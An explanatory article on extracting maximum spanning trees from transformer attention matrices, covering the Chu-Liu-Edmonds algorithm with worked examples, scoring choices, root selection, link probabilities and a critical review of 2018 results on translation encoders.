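# Maximum spanning trees over transformer attention weights

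## From attention weights to a graph of tokens

A maximum spanning tree over attention weights compactly summarizes one small part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At many points in the network, it computes a table of weights that sets how much each token's vector draws on the vectors of the other tokens. One can read such a table as a graph, with the tokens as nodes and the weights as the strengths of the links between them. A standard algorithm keeps the set of links with the largest total weight that connects every token without forming a loop. Computational linguists began building these trees around 2018, mostly to find out whether they resemble the sentence's grammatical structure.

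Extracting trees is attractive because it reduces the amount of data. The base version of BERT, a much-studied English language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the large version has 384 heads in total. Each head produces its own table for every sentence, so the base version produces 144 tables of 400 weights for a 20-token sentence, or 57,600 numbers. A tree drawn from one of these tables keeps 19 links, and in general an n × n table reduces to n−1 links.

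Another way to thin out a table is to keep only the links in a top percentile of weight, which can leave some tokens with no link and others with many. *HalluZig* (2026), a method for detecting false statements in a model's output, does this. The usual argument for a tree is that people can read it. In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) concede that graphs are more general but argue that arbitrary complex ones are often hard to interpret. Their own trees link tokens whose internal vectors lie close together and don't use attention weights, so their results don't carry over here, though the argument does. But the algorithm returns a tree for any table, even one full of random numbers, so getting a tree is no evidence that the model arranges its tokens as one.

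### How an attention head fills its table

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. Each token enters the network as a vector, and a stack of layers revises these vectors one layer at a time. Every layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token i, a head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ scores how well the key of token j fits the query of token i. The head turns these scores into weights:

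A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

This operation, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights for token i add up to 1. The head's output for token i is a weighted sum of values, Σⱼ A(i, j) vⱼ. If we stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Here d is the number of components in each query and key vector, 64 in the original model. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d, so scores tend to grow in magnitude as d increases. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish, so they divided the scores by √d to prevent this.

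The attention matrix A is the part of the formula that is multiplied by V. Row i shows how token i spreads its attention, and "token i attends to token j" means that A(i, j) is large. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, call the weight naturally interpretable because it measures how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. An attention tree uses A without the value vectors, although a large weight on a very small value vector adds little to the head's output. Researchers disagree about how far the weights explain what a model does.

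The type of transformer determines which entries in the table can be nonzero. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other, so the table is full. A causal language model predicts text from left to right, so a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so every weight above the diagonal of the table is zero.

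### Which end of the link is the parent

In the graph, the tokens are the nodes, and each entry of the attention matrix is the weight of a link from one token to another. The links are directed because A(i, j) and A(j, i) differ. A spanning tree is a subset of links that connects all the nodes without a cycle. Its directed form is an arborescence, in which one node is the root, every other node has exactly one parent, and a path leads from the root to each of them. The attention tree is the arborescence with the greatest total weight.

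An attention matrix does not define which token is the parent, however, so the analyst has to choose a convention. Under the attended-as-parent convention, a token's parent is a token it attends to. Under the attender-as-parent convention, a token's parent is a token that attends to it. An invented matrix for the sentence "the dog barked" shows how much this choice matters.

| Attending token | weight on "the" | weight on "dog" | weight on "barked" |
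|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| barked | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Let "barked" be the root. With attended-as-parent, each remaining token's possible parents are in its own row. "The" attaches to "dog" with weight 0.7 and "dog" attaches to "barked" with weight 0.6, for a total of 1.3, and no other tree has a higher total. With attender-as-parent, each token's possible parents are in its own column. The heaviest weight on "the" comes from "barked" (0.4) and the heaviest weight on "dog" comes from "the" (0.7), so "dog" attaches to "the" and "the" attaches to "barked". The two conventions produce different trees from the same table, and only the first tree matches the grammar of the sentence.

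Published work differs on whether the attending or the attended token should be the parent. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) draw each link from the attending token to the attended one and start the tree at the root, which makes the attending token the parent. Clark and colleagues tested both directions for individual grammatical relations in BERT. For all but one of the relations they list, the match was better when the dependent word attended to its parent. They think this is likely because a word has only one parent but can have several dependents. Their result gives some support for treating the attended token as the parent.

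Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, avoid the choice by multiplying A(i, j) by A(j, i), so a link scores high only if each token attends to the other. In the example, this gives 0.21 for "the" and "dog", 0.24 for "dog" and "barked", and 0.08 for "the" and "barked". The best tree again links the words grammatically, but the links have no direction. This method cannot work in a causal model, where one of the two weights is always zero. For the same reason, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) can treat the attention of causal models as an undirected graph without losing any weights.

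### The borrowing from grammar

The method comes from dependency parsing, the automatic analysis of a sentence into links between words. In a dependency tree, every word except one, the root, attaches to the word it depends on. In "John hit the ball with the bat", the first "the" attaches to "ball", and "ball" attaches to "hit". Linguists often call the word that another word depends on its "head", a term unrelated to attention heads. Thomson (2017), in *Graph-based Dependency Parsing (Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm)*, describes a parse as a graph with no cycles, a single root, and a directed path from that root to every other word. This kind of graph is called an arborescence.

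*Non-projective Dependency Parsing using Spanning Tree Algorithms* (McDonald, Pereira and colleagues, 2005) turned this observation into a parser. The parser gives each ordered pair of words a score s(i, j) = w·f(i, j), where f(i, j) is a list of features of the pair and w is a list of weights learned from human-annotated sentences. The score of a tree is the sum of the scores of its links, so parsing means finding the maximum spanning tree, which the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm from the 1960s does exactly. The algorithm also allows links that cross when drawn above the sentence, as they do in 23% of the sentences in the Czech collection used in the paper. Attention trees can have crossing links too.

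Like this parser's table of scores, an attention matrix has one number for every ordered pair of words. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, treated the attention weights of translation models as such scores and ran the same algorithm on them. Ravishankar and colleagues later stated the similarity explicitly and gave it as the reason to ask whether attention captures dependency trees.

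McDonald and colleagues trained their parser to score the correct parent of each word above every other candidate by a margin, but ordinary language model training does not reward attention weights for forming a good tree. The parser also adds an artificial root node and scores the link from it to each word, so the search chooses the root along with the rest of the tree. An attention matrix has no such node. Raganato and Tiedemann took the root from the human annotation, as did Htut and colleagues, who noted that this may slightly inflate their results.

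Comparing an attention tree with grammar requires a gold tree, the analysis that human annotators gave the sentence. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words that the tree attaches to the correct parent. The undirected version (UUAS) is the percentage of gold links that the tree recovers, ignoring direction. In the example above, the attender-as-parent tree has a UAS of 33%, because it gets only the root right, and the root was given. Its UUAS is 50%, because it links "the" with "dog", though in the wrong direction.

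Neither figure means much without comparison to a branching baseline, a trivial tree that links each word to its neighbour. Ravishankar and colleagues found that linking all adjacent words recovers 36% of the gold links in English and 55% in Korean. Studies name these baselines differently, so it helps to check each definition. Clark and colleagues, for example, use "right-branching" to mean that the parent is always to the right of the word.

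### Decisions that come before the tree

The analyst has to prepare the matrix before running the algorithm. Papers tend to describe the preparation steps in only a sentence or two, but each step can change the tree.

A token cannot be its own parent, so the tree must exclude the diagonal of the attention matrix. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), for instance, defines links only between distinct tokens. Excluding the diagonal is harmless for many heads, but it discards most of the weight in heads that focus on the word itself. Raganato and Tiedemann found more such heads in the first layer of their translation models. If a token keeps 95% of its attention for itself, its parent is chosen using the remaining 5%, and the finished tree shows that link the same way as one with a weight of 0.9.

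Something similar happens with delimiters. BERT adds a marker at the start of the text and a separator at the end, and neither belongs in a grammatical tree. Htut and colleagues and Ravishankar and colleagues both delete the rows and columns of these markers. Clark and colleagues measured how much attention the separator receives in BERT, and in layers 6 to 10 it is more than half. Deleting it therefore removes most of what those heads do, and unless the analyst rescales the rows they no longer add up to 1. The same team reports that ignoring the markers barely changes the accuracy of most heads, but that test took the single most attended word for each word and built no tree. In a tree the links compete, and a row that has lost most of its weight has less influence on which links survive. (Causal models have a related problem, the attention sink: a token, usually the first, that draws much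 of the attention whatever it says.)

Models often split a rare word into several subword tokens, while gold trees have one node per word, so the pieces have to be merged. About 8% of the words in the data of Clark and colleagues were split. They sum the pieces' columns, because attention to any piece is attention to the word, and average the rows, which keeps each row's total at 1. Ravishankar and colleagues do the same. Htut and colleagues sum both the columns and the rows, so the row for a word made of two pieces totals 2.

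Under attender-as-parent that is a real advantage, because a word's row holds its scores as a possible parent of the other words. Suppose that "barked" in the example had reached the model as two pieces and that its row in the table is the average of their rows. Summing the rows instead gives 0.8 for "the" and 0.8 for "dog". "Dog" then attaches to "barked" rather than to "the", whose weight on "dog" is only 0.7. The UAS of the tree rises from 33% to 67% although the model hasn't changed. Under attended-as-parent the tree stays the same, because the root's row isn't used.

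Raganato and Tiedemann avoided the problem by training translation models on whole words, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words per language. They acknowledged that this made the translation scores look low for a transformer.

The last decision is which table to use. Raganato and Tiedemann, Htut and colleagues, and Ravishankar and colleagues all build a separate tree for each head. *HalluZig* averages all the heads of a layer before it builds its graph, and a third option is to pool every head in the model. Averaging hides specialisation, because if one head links nouns to their articles and another links each word to the next, the averaged table mixes the two patterns and may give a tree that neither head would. When the heads are kept separate, a study with 144 trees per sentence usually reports the best-scoring head. If the study uses the same gold trees to pick that head and to score it,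 part of the head's lead over the others may be luck.

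## How the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm finds the tree

Once the analyst has prepared the table and fixed a root, the next step is to find the attention tree among the nⁿ⁻² possible trees for a sentence of n tokens. There are 16 possible trees for 4 tokens and about 2.6 × 10²³ for 20, too many to check one by one.

In 1965 Yoeng-Jin Chu and Tseng-Hong Liu published an exact method that avoids this, in *On the Shortest Arborescence of a Directed Graph*. Edmonds arrived at it independently in *Optimum Branchings* (1967). One use he suggested was finding the cheapest way to send a message from one node of a network to all the others. Chu and Liu minimise the total weight and Edmonds maximises it, but reversing the sign of every weight turns one problem into the other. *Finding Optimum Branchings* (Tarjan, 1977) calls the two algorithms virtually identical. F. C. Bock published a third version in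 1971, which works on a matrix instead of a graph. *Reformulation and Equivalence of Bock's Algorithm for Exact Dependency Parsing* (2026) proves that Bock's algorithm corresponds to Tarjan's implementation of Edmonds's method, provided both merge nodes in a set order and break ties the same way.

### Why a simpler search fails

For undirected trees, a simple search goes through the links from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one that doesn't close a loop. Edmonds pointed out that this doesn't always work for arborescences.

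Suppose a sentence contains the words "the", "cat" and "chased", with "chased" as the root, and each link makes the attended word the parent of the word attending to it. "The" gives 0.50 of its attention to "cat" and 0.45 to "chased", while "cat" gives 0.45 to "the" and 0.05 to "chased". The simple search starts with the heaviest link, which makes "cat" the parent of "the". That leaves only "chased" as a parent for "cat", at 0.05, for a total of 0.55. The heaviest tree has "chased" as the parent of "the" and "the" as the parent of "cat", for a total of 0.90.

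Zwick (2013), in lecture notes on the algorithm, makes the same point about the rules that justify fast searches for undirected trees: they no longer hold once links have a direction. (The simple search is enough if the analyst first makes the matrix symmetric, as Ravishankar and colleagues do.)

### The steps

The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm also begins with greedy choices, but it can revise them later:

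1. Give each token except the root the parent with the heaviest link to it.
2. If these links contain no cycle, they form the best tree. Stop.
3. If they do contain a cycle, merge its tokens into a single node. For every link that would give one of these tokens a parent outside the cycle, subtract the weight of the link it would replace. All other links keep their weights.
4. Run the algorithm on the smaller graph.
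5. Undo the merger. The link that now enters the cycle gives one token an outside parent, so that token drops its old parent. The other tokens in the cycle keep theirs.

This example applies the algorithm to an invented attention matrix for "the cat chased mice". "Chased" is the root, so the algorithm ignores its row. It also ignores the weight from each other token to itself, which is 0.10, because a tree can't contain self-loops.

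| Attending token | the | cat | chased | mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | – | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| cat | 0.50 | – | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| mice | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | – |

In step 1, "the" goes under "cat" (0.70), "cat" goes under "the" (0.50) and "mice" goes under "chased" (0.60). The total is 1.80, but "the" and "cat" are each other's parents and no path from the root reaches them. The algorithm therefore merges the two and adjusts the weights of the four links that could connect the pair to the rest of the sentence.

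| Possible link into the cycle | Weight | Weight of the link it replaces | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" under "chased" | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| "the" under "mice" | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| "cat" under "chased" | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| "cat" under "mice" | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

Breaking the cycle reduces the total weight by at least 0.20. In the smaller graph, the merged node goes under "chased". So does "mice", because its link to "chased" (0.60) outweighs its best link to the merged node (0.25), and no cycle remains. Undoing the merger puts "cat" under "chased" and leaves "the" under "cat". The final tree weighs 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 1.60, which is 59% of the 2.70 of attention from these three tokens to other tokens. The tree also matches the grammar, even though "cat" attends more to "the" than to the verb.

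Sometimes the smaller graph contains a new cycle, and the algorithm has to merge again. Thomson works through a case like this with three nodes and a root. After the second merger, two of the links from the root tie with an adjusted weight of −4. They lead to different trees, each with a total weight of 21, and the algorithm returns only one of them.

Published versions differ in how they adjust the weights. Thomson subtracts the weight of the replaced link, as in the table above. Edmonds also adds the weight of the lightest link in the cycle. *Please Mind the Root* (2020), a paper on using the algorithm in parsers, instead adds the weights of all the cycle links that would remain. "Cat" under "chased" then scores 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00, and the tree in the smaller graph already has the final total of 1.60. These differences don't affect which tree is chosen, because they shift every link into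 the cycle by the same amount and each tree of the smaller graph uses exactly one of those links.

### Why the result is optimal

No tree can weigh more than the greedy links from step 1, because each token already has its heaviest parent. If those links form a tree, that tree has the maximum weight. *Dependency Parsing as Head Selection* (2016) describes a parser that picks a parent for each word separately and runs the full algorithm only when the picks contain a cycle. In a causal language model, no cycle can arise if each token's parent is a token it attends to, because every parent comes earlier in the text.

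The harder case is when the greedy choices form a cycle. In any tree, a path from the root to the cycle reaches one of the cycle's tokens first, say "cat". If "cat" keeps its parent and every other token in the cycle takes its greedy parent, the total weight can't fall, because each new link is at least as heavy as the one it replaces. The result is still a tree, since going up from any token in the cycle leads to "cat" and from there to the root.

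At least one of the heaviest trees keeps every link of the cycle except one. The algorithm then only has to decide which token in the cycle gets a parent outside the cycle, and the adjusted weights show exactly how each choice affects the tree's total weight. The heaviest tree of the smaller graph therefore expands into a heaviest tree of the original graph. Each merger reduces the number of nodes, so the process must end.

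*Please Mind the Root* gives a proof along these lines. Edmonds's own proof uses linear programming. He constructs a solution to a paired (dual) problem whose value equals the weight of the tree found, so no tree can be heavier. Karp (1971) later gave a simpler argument in *A simple derivation of Edmonds' algorithm for optimum branchings*.

### Running time

Step 1 reads about n² numbers, where n is the number of tokens, and there can be up to about n mergers, so the usual implementation takes O(n³) time in the worst case. Tarjan reduced this to O(n²) for dense graphs, in which almost every pair of nodes has a link, as in an encoder's attention matrix. His version records which nodes have merged instead of rebuilding the graph each time. No algorithm can do better than O(n²) on a full table, because reading the table takes that long. Tarjan's published description contained a small error,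 which Camerini, Fratta and Maffioli corrected in 1979.

For a 20-token sentence, the difference is between about 8,000 steps and 400, and a computer can do either in no noticeable time. The difference matters a lot for a 10,000-token document, where it is between 10¹² steps and 10⁸ for every attention head.

The version with the better worst-case time isn't always faster in practice, though. Stanojević and Cohen (2021), in *A Root of a Problem*, timed both versions on sentences of up to about 100 words. With scores from a trained English parser, the simple version was faster than Tarjan's, because it can stop early when the greedy links already form a tree. With random scores, Tarjan's version was faster. In both cases, the fastest method was to check whether the greedy links formed a tree and run Tarjan's version only if they didn't. Attention matrices may well behave more like the random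 scores, since ordinary training doesn't push them towards trees.

Few analysts need to implement the algorithm themselves. AllenNLP's *chu_liu_edmonds* module, for example, takes a matrix of scores and returns the maximum tree. Users should check whether such a tool expects parents in the rows or the columns, because passing in the transposed matrix swaps parents and children without raising an error.

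### Adding weights or multiplying them

So far the weight of a tree has been the sum of its links' weights. Probabilistic parsers usually treat each weight as the probability that a word has a certain parent, and look for the tree with the largest product of weights. The algorithm doesn't change, because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms.

The two rules can produce different trees. Suppose "the" now attends to "cat" with weight 0.70, "chased" with 0.25 and "mice" with 0.03, and "cat" attends to "the" with weight 0.50, "chased" with 0.10 and "mice" with 0.05. The remaining 0.02 and 0.35 are their attention to themselves. The row for "mice" stays the same. The greedy links and their cycle are also unchanged, but the best way to break the cycle now depends on the rule.

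| Tree ("mice" under "chased" in both) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| "the" under "cat", "cat" under "chased" | 1.40 | 0.042 |
| "the" under "chased", "cat" under "the" | 1.35 | 0.075 |

If a tree's score is the sum of its link weights, the algorithm picks the move that loses the least weight. Moving "cat" from "the" to "chased" reduces its link's weight from 0.50 to 0.10, a loss of 0.40. Moving "the" from "cat" to "chased" reduces its link's weight from 0.70 to 0.25, a loss of 0.45, so "cat" moves. If the score is the product of the weights, the algorithm picks the move that keeps the larger fraction of the old link's weight. "Cat" would keep a fifth and "the" more than a third, so "the" moves.

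The two rules suit different purposes. Maximizing the sum gives the tree that retains the most attention, which suits a summary of the table. That tree may include one very weak link if the others are strong. Maximizing the product gives the most likely tree if each token draws a parent at random in proportion to its attention and we keep only the draws that form a tree. Under this rule, a single link of 0.001 can keep an otherwise strong tree from being chosen.

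Edmonds's original algorithm looks for the heaviest branching, a structure that may leave nodes without a parent, so it never includes a link with a negative weight. When the link weights are logarithms of attention weights below 1, they are all negative, and a program that solves this version of the problem would return no links. Edmonds's remedy is to add the same large constant to every link weight. Every spanning tree has n−1 links, so this raises the total weight of each tree by the same amount and doesn't change which tree is heaviest.

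### What the softmax does to the tree

Products have another property that sums lack. Write s(i, j) for the score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d before the softmax. The logarithm of an attention weight is then

log A(i, j) = s(i, j) − cᵢ, where cᵢ = log Σₗ exp(s(i, l))

The constant cᵢ, the softmax's normaliser, depends on the attending token i but not on j. Under attended-as-parent, each token except the root r contributes exactly one link, and that link comes from its own row. If p(i) is the parent of token i, the tree's total log weight is

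Σᵢ≠ᵣ s(i, p(i)) − Σᵢ≠ᵣ cᵢ

The second sum is the same for every tree with root r, so it doesn't affect which of them has the highest total. The algorithm therefore finds the same tree from the log weights as from the scores before the softmax.

Temperature therefore makes no difference either. Temperature is a number T that divides all the scores before the softmax. A high T evens out the weights and a low T sharpens them. In the formula, dividing by T shrinks the first sum by the same factor for every tree and changes the second sum by the same amount for every tree, so the ranking doesn't change. Grünewald (2021) proved this for parsers in *Maximum Spanning Trees Are Invariant to Temperature Scaling in Graph-based Dependency Parsing*. He found the result somewhat surprising because the tree depends on all the probabilities, not only on the largest one in each row. The √d in the attention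 formula is itself a temperature, so removing that division from the finished model's head would not change a tree built on log weights.

For the same reason, rescaling the rows after deleting the delimiters doesn't change the tree. Rescaling multiplies every weight in a row by the same constant, which adds the same amount to each weight's logarithm.

None of this holds with raw weights. Changing the temperature changes the differences between the weights in a row, and by different amounts in different rows. In the matrix from the sum-and-product example, the sum rule puts "cat" under "chased" at the original temperature. If we double the temperature, that tree has a sum of 1.106 and loses to the tree that puts "the" under "chased" and "cat" under "the", which has a sum of 1.114. Two heads with the same preferences can thus produce different trees because one is sharper than the other. The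 product rule picks the same tree at both temperatures.

It also fails for log weights under attender-as-parent. The weight of a link then comes from the parent's row, so the parent's constant is subtracted from the total once for each of its children. Trees that distribute the children differently get different corrections, which change with the temperature.

### Where the root comes from

All of this assumes a root, which the attention matrix doesn't supply. Text without annotation has no gold tree to take it from either.

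An alternative is to try every token as the root and keep the heaviest tree. We need the row for "chased" to do this for "the cat chased mice". Suppose that row gives 0.40 to "cat", 0.35 to "mice", 0.05 to "the" and 0.20 to "chased" itself. The heaviest trees weigh 1.50 with "the" as root, 1.70 with "cat", 1.60 with "chased" and 1.35 with "mice". We therefore keep the tree rooted at "cat", which has "the" and "chased" under "cat" and "mice" under "chased".

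This tree has the same three links as the earlier one, but the link between "cat" and "chased" is reversed. If the gold tree is the grammatical one, the UUAS is still 100%, but the UAS drops from 100% to 50% because "cat" and "chased" both have the wrong head. A study that takes the root from the gold tree avoids such errors, so its UAS isn't comparable with that of a study that has to find the root.

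The search over roots is also biased. Under attended-as-parent, the total leaves out the root's own row, so the search favours a root whose row would add little, such as a token that attends mostly to itself or spreads its attention thinly. There is no reason to expect this token to be the main verb. The invariance to temperature doesn't extend to this search, because trees with different roots leave out different constants cᵢ, so changing the temperature can change which root is chosen.

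Parsers handle the problem by adding an artificial root node with a link to every word. *Structure Learning for Directed Trees with Zero-Inflated Compositional Nodes* (2026) uses the same device for statistical data and estimates the weight of each of these links separately. Attention provides no such weights, so the analyst has to choose them. The most neutral choice is to give every link from the root the same weight.

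The algorithm may then attach several tokens to the artificial node, which splits the sentence into separate trees. Even trained parsers make this mistake. *Please Mind the Root* tested a parser on 63 collections of annotated sentences and found more than one word attached to the root in 1.80% of the trees on average. The worst rate was 24%, for Kurmanji, which had 20 training sentences.

Stanojević and Cohen ensure that the tree has only one root by subtracting a constant from the weight of every link to the artificial root. If the constant is large enough, any tree that uses one such link outweighs any tree that uses more than one. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so for n tokens a weight of −(n+1) on each artificial link is enough. A single run of the algorithm then finds the best tree over all possible roots, whereas trying each token as the root would take n runs. This is the same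 search done faster, so the bias remains.

### How secure a link is

Several measures can tell a link that won clearly from one that won by a hair.

The simplest measure is the share of attention that the tree keeps, 59% in the main example. For comparison, if every token spread its attention evenly over the others, any tree would keep 1/(n−1) of it, or 33% for four tokens. The greedy links kept 1.80 of 2.70, so no tree could have kept more than 67%, and the example tree is fairly close to that limit. For a 20-token sentence, evenly spread attention would give about 5%, so shares from sentences of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

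The share describes the tree as a whole. To test a single link, we can delete it from the graph, run the algorithm again and see how much less the new best tree weighs. Repeating this for every link in the original tree also finds the second-best tree. In the example, the second-best tree puts "cat" under "mice" and weighs 1.40, which is 0.20 less than the best tree. Two trees of three links each can differ in at most three links, so the best tree stays the best as long as no weight changes by more than a sixth of that margin, about 0.03. Stanojević and Cohen list published algorithms that find the k best trees directly.

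A margin compares a link with only one rival, but a link may have many weak rivals that add up. Link probabilities include them all. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *Efficient Computation of Expectations under Spanning Tree Distributions*, define the weight of a tree as the product of its link weights. Dividing this by Z, the sum of the weights of all possible trees, gives the tree's probability. The probability of a link is the sum of the probabilities of the trees that contain it.

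Adding up all the trees looks hopeless for a long sentence, but the matrix-tree theorem gives Z as the determinant of a single matrix, which takes O(n³) time. To build this matrix, called the Laplacian, put the total weight of a token's possible links to parents on the diagonal, put the negative of each individual weight elsewhere, and leave out the root. For the main example this gives:

| | the | cat | mice |
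|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| cat | −0.50 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| mice | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.90 |

Each row of an attention matrix adds up to 1, so this is the identity matrix minus the attention matrix, with the root's row and column removed. (Zmigrod and colleagues swap the rows and columns, which doesn't change the determinant.) The determinant is 0.371, and multiplying the weights in each of the 16 trees and adding the products gives the same number. The best tree has a product of 0.126, so its probability is 0.126 / 0.371, or about 34%.

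Differentiating Z gives the link probabilities. A link's weight w is a factor exactly once in the weight of every tree that contains the link, so w · ∂Z/∂w is the total weight of those trees, and dividing by Z gives the link's probability. *Unbiased and Efficient Sampling of Dependency Trees* (2022) uses the equivalent fact that the gradient of log Z contains all the link probabilities, which standard machine learning software can compute all at once.

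| Link in the best tree | Attention weight | Lead over the best tree without it | Probability | Probability if all weights were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" under "cat" | 0.70 | 0.40 | 62% | 25% |
| "cat" under "chased" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 65% | 50% |
| "mice" under "chased" | 0.60 | 0.35 | 74% | 50% |

Which link is weakest depends on the measure. "Cat" under "chased" has the lowest weight and the smallest lead, but it is slightly more probable than "the" under "cat". The heaviest link from "cat" goes to "the", and many trees can't use it because they already put "the" under "cat". In those trees, "cat" is more likely to go under "chased".

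The last column shows why each probability should be compared with a baseline. With equal weights, a given link to the root appears in 2/n of all trees, and any other possible link in 1/n, so links to the root are twice as likely regardless of attention. Relative to this baseline, the attention weights make the most difference to the link that places "the" under "cat".

Zmigrod and colleagues show how to compute the entropy of the table's distribution over trees, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, without listing the trees. In the example, the entropy is equivalent to a choice among about 8.7 equally likely trees out of 16, so much of the probability lies on trees other than the best one.

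These probabilities are based on the product rule, so they can seem to conflict with a tree chosen by the sum rule. In the sum-and-product example, the tree with the largest sum puts "the" under "cat". That link has the largest weight in the table, 0.70, but a probability of only 35%. Temperature also changes the probabilities, although it doesn't change which tree has the largest product. Halving the temperature in the main example doubles that tree's probability, from 34% to 68%.

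## Translation encoders in 2018

Researchers first built trees from attention weights using translation models. Two teams presented such trees in November 2018 at a workshop in Brussels on interpreting neural networks. Raganato and Tiedemann ran the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm on one attention head at a time, in what seems to be the method's first use on an ordinary transformer. *Inducing Grammars with and for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) had mentioned the algorithm six months earlier, but for a model whose attention was designed to represent a dependency tree.

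The seven models were small by today's standards. Each had an encoder that processed an English sentence and a decoder that produced the translation in Czech, German, Chinese, Russian, Finnish, Estonian or Turkish. The trees come only from the encoder, which had six layers of eight heads. Every tree therefore represents an English sentence, and the target language affects it only through what the encoder learned in order to translate into that language.

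### 336 trees for every sentence

Seven models with 48 heads each give 336 trees per sentence. Raganato and Tiedemann scored these trees on the 1,000 English sentences of the Parallel Universal Dependencies (PUD) collection, which come from newswire and Wikipedia. They supplied the gold root for these trees, so they also supplied it for the comparison trees.

| Trees | UAS (%) |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10.1 |
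| Left-branching | 10.39 |
| Average of all 336 heads | 17.5 |
| Right-branching | 35.08 |
| Second-best head (English to Russian) | 36.08 |
| Best head (English to Chinese) | 38.87 |
| Parser trained on annotated sentences | 88.22 |

The random score is about what we would expect when the root is given. In a 20-word sentence, the root alone adds 5 percentage points. Each of the other 19 words has 19 possible parents, so random links get about one more word right, bringing the total to 10%.

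Raganato and Tiedemann don't define the two branching trees, but the scores fit English if "right-branching" means that each word's parent is the next word. Articles, adjectives and auxiliary verbs often come immediately before the word they depend on, so a tree built from only the root and the word order gives more than a third of the words the correct parent.

Only 16 of the 336 heads beat that tree, 15 of them by one point or less. More than half of the heads score below 15.

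| Target language | Training sentences (millions) | Best head (UAS, %) | Heads above 35.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 51.4 | 36.02 | 3 |
| German | 25.7 | 35.94 | 4 |
| Chinese | 23.9 | 38.87 | 4 |
| Russian | 9.1 | 36.08 | 4 |
| Finnish | 3.0 | 35.30 | 1 |
| Estonian | 1.1 | 35.07 | 0 |
| Turkish | 0.2 | 31.81 | 0 |

The models with little training data do worse, and Raganato and Tiedemann conclude that more data helps a model learn better syntactic relations, up to a point. But the larger models' scores cluster just above the right-branching tree's score, so the results would look the same if more data only made some heads attend more consistently to the neighbouring word.

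### What the best heads link

Raganato and Tiedemann inspected the trees and found that the high-scoring ones mostly link each word to the next, which captures most compounds and fixed expressions. One head of the Czech model scores exactly 35.08, and three heads in other models score between 35.03 and 35.07. These four heads probably produce the right-branching tree, or one very close to it, for almost every sentence.

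Raganato and Tiedemann also don't state which end of a link is the parent, and that choice determines which heads score high. If the attended word is the parent, a head that always attends to the next word produces the right-branching tree. If the attending word is the parent, that tree comes from a head that always attends to the previous word. In either case, a head that always attends to the word on the other side produces a left-branching tree and scores about 10, although its pattern is just as regular. This may explain some of the many low scores.

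Other work on translation models confirms that attention to nearby words is common. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) examines a five-layer English-to-German model and finds that the strongest weight of most heads falls close to the current word. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) trained models with seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer replaced by fixed patterns such as "attend to the previous word". Their English-to-German model scored 24.63 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 25.02 with eight learned heads. With little training data, fixed patterns improved the score by up to 3 points.

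They then disabled one head at a time in the model with fixed patterns. Removing the previous-word head lowered the English-to-German model's score by about 3 BLEU points, while removing the only learned head lowered it by 0.6. Links between neighbouring words can therefore be important to a translation model, so a chain-shaped attention tree may describe its head well even though it is poor evidence of grammar.

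One head of the Czech model has a UAS of only 23.89, but in the sentence that Raganato and Tiedemann show, it links "dress" to "stuffy", which are not next to each other. They interpret this as an attempt to capture longer dependencies. Another head in the same layer mostly links neighbouring words and has a UAS of 35.20. Ranking heads by UAS makes the neighbour-linking head look much more grammatical, although it may add nothing to what word order already provides.

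But the "dress" example is only one link in one tree. The algorithm has to connect every word, so it can include a long link even if its attention weight is low. Showing that the head tracks a grammatical relation would require counting how often it finds that relation across many sentences, then comparing that with how often a guess based on distance would find it.

### Whether the models learn syntax

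Raganato and Tiedemann conclude that every layer has at least one head that encodes a significant amount of syntactic dependencies. The comparison with random trees supports this. Even in the weakest case, the fourth layer of the Turkish model, the best head scores 21.53, about twice the random score.

The right-branching tree is a more useful baseline than a random tree, which any consistent preference for the following word also beats. The best head beats the right-branching tree by 3.79 points, and in two of the seven models no head beats it. Raganato and Tiedemann acknowledge that the best scores are not much above this baseline, and take this as a sign that longer and more complex dependencies are hard to encode.

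Choosing the best head after seeing the scores exaggerates even this lead. The 1,000 sentences contain about 21,000 words, so each score has a sampling error of roughly a third of a point. If all 336 heads had a true accuracy of 35% and their errors were independent, the highest score would still be about 36. Of the 16 heads, 15 lead by a point or less, so their leads could be partly or wholly due to chance.

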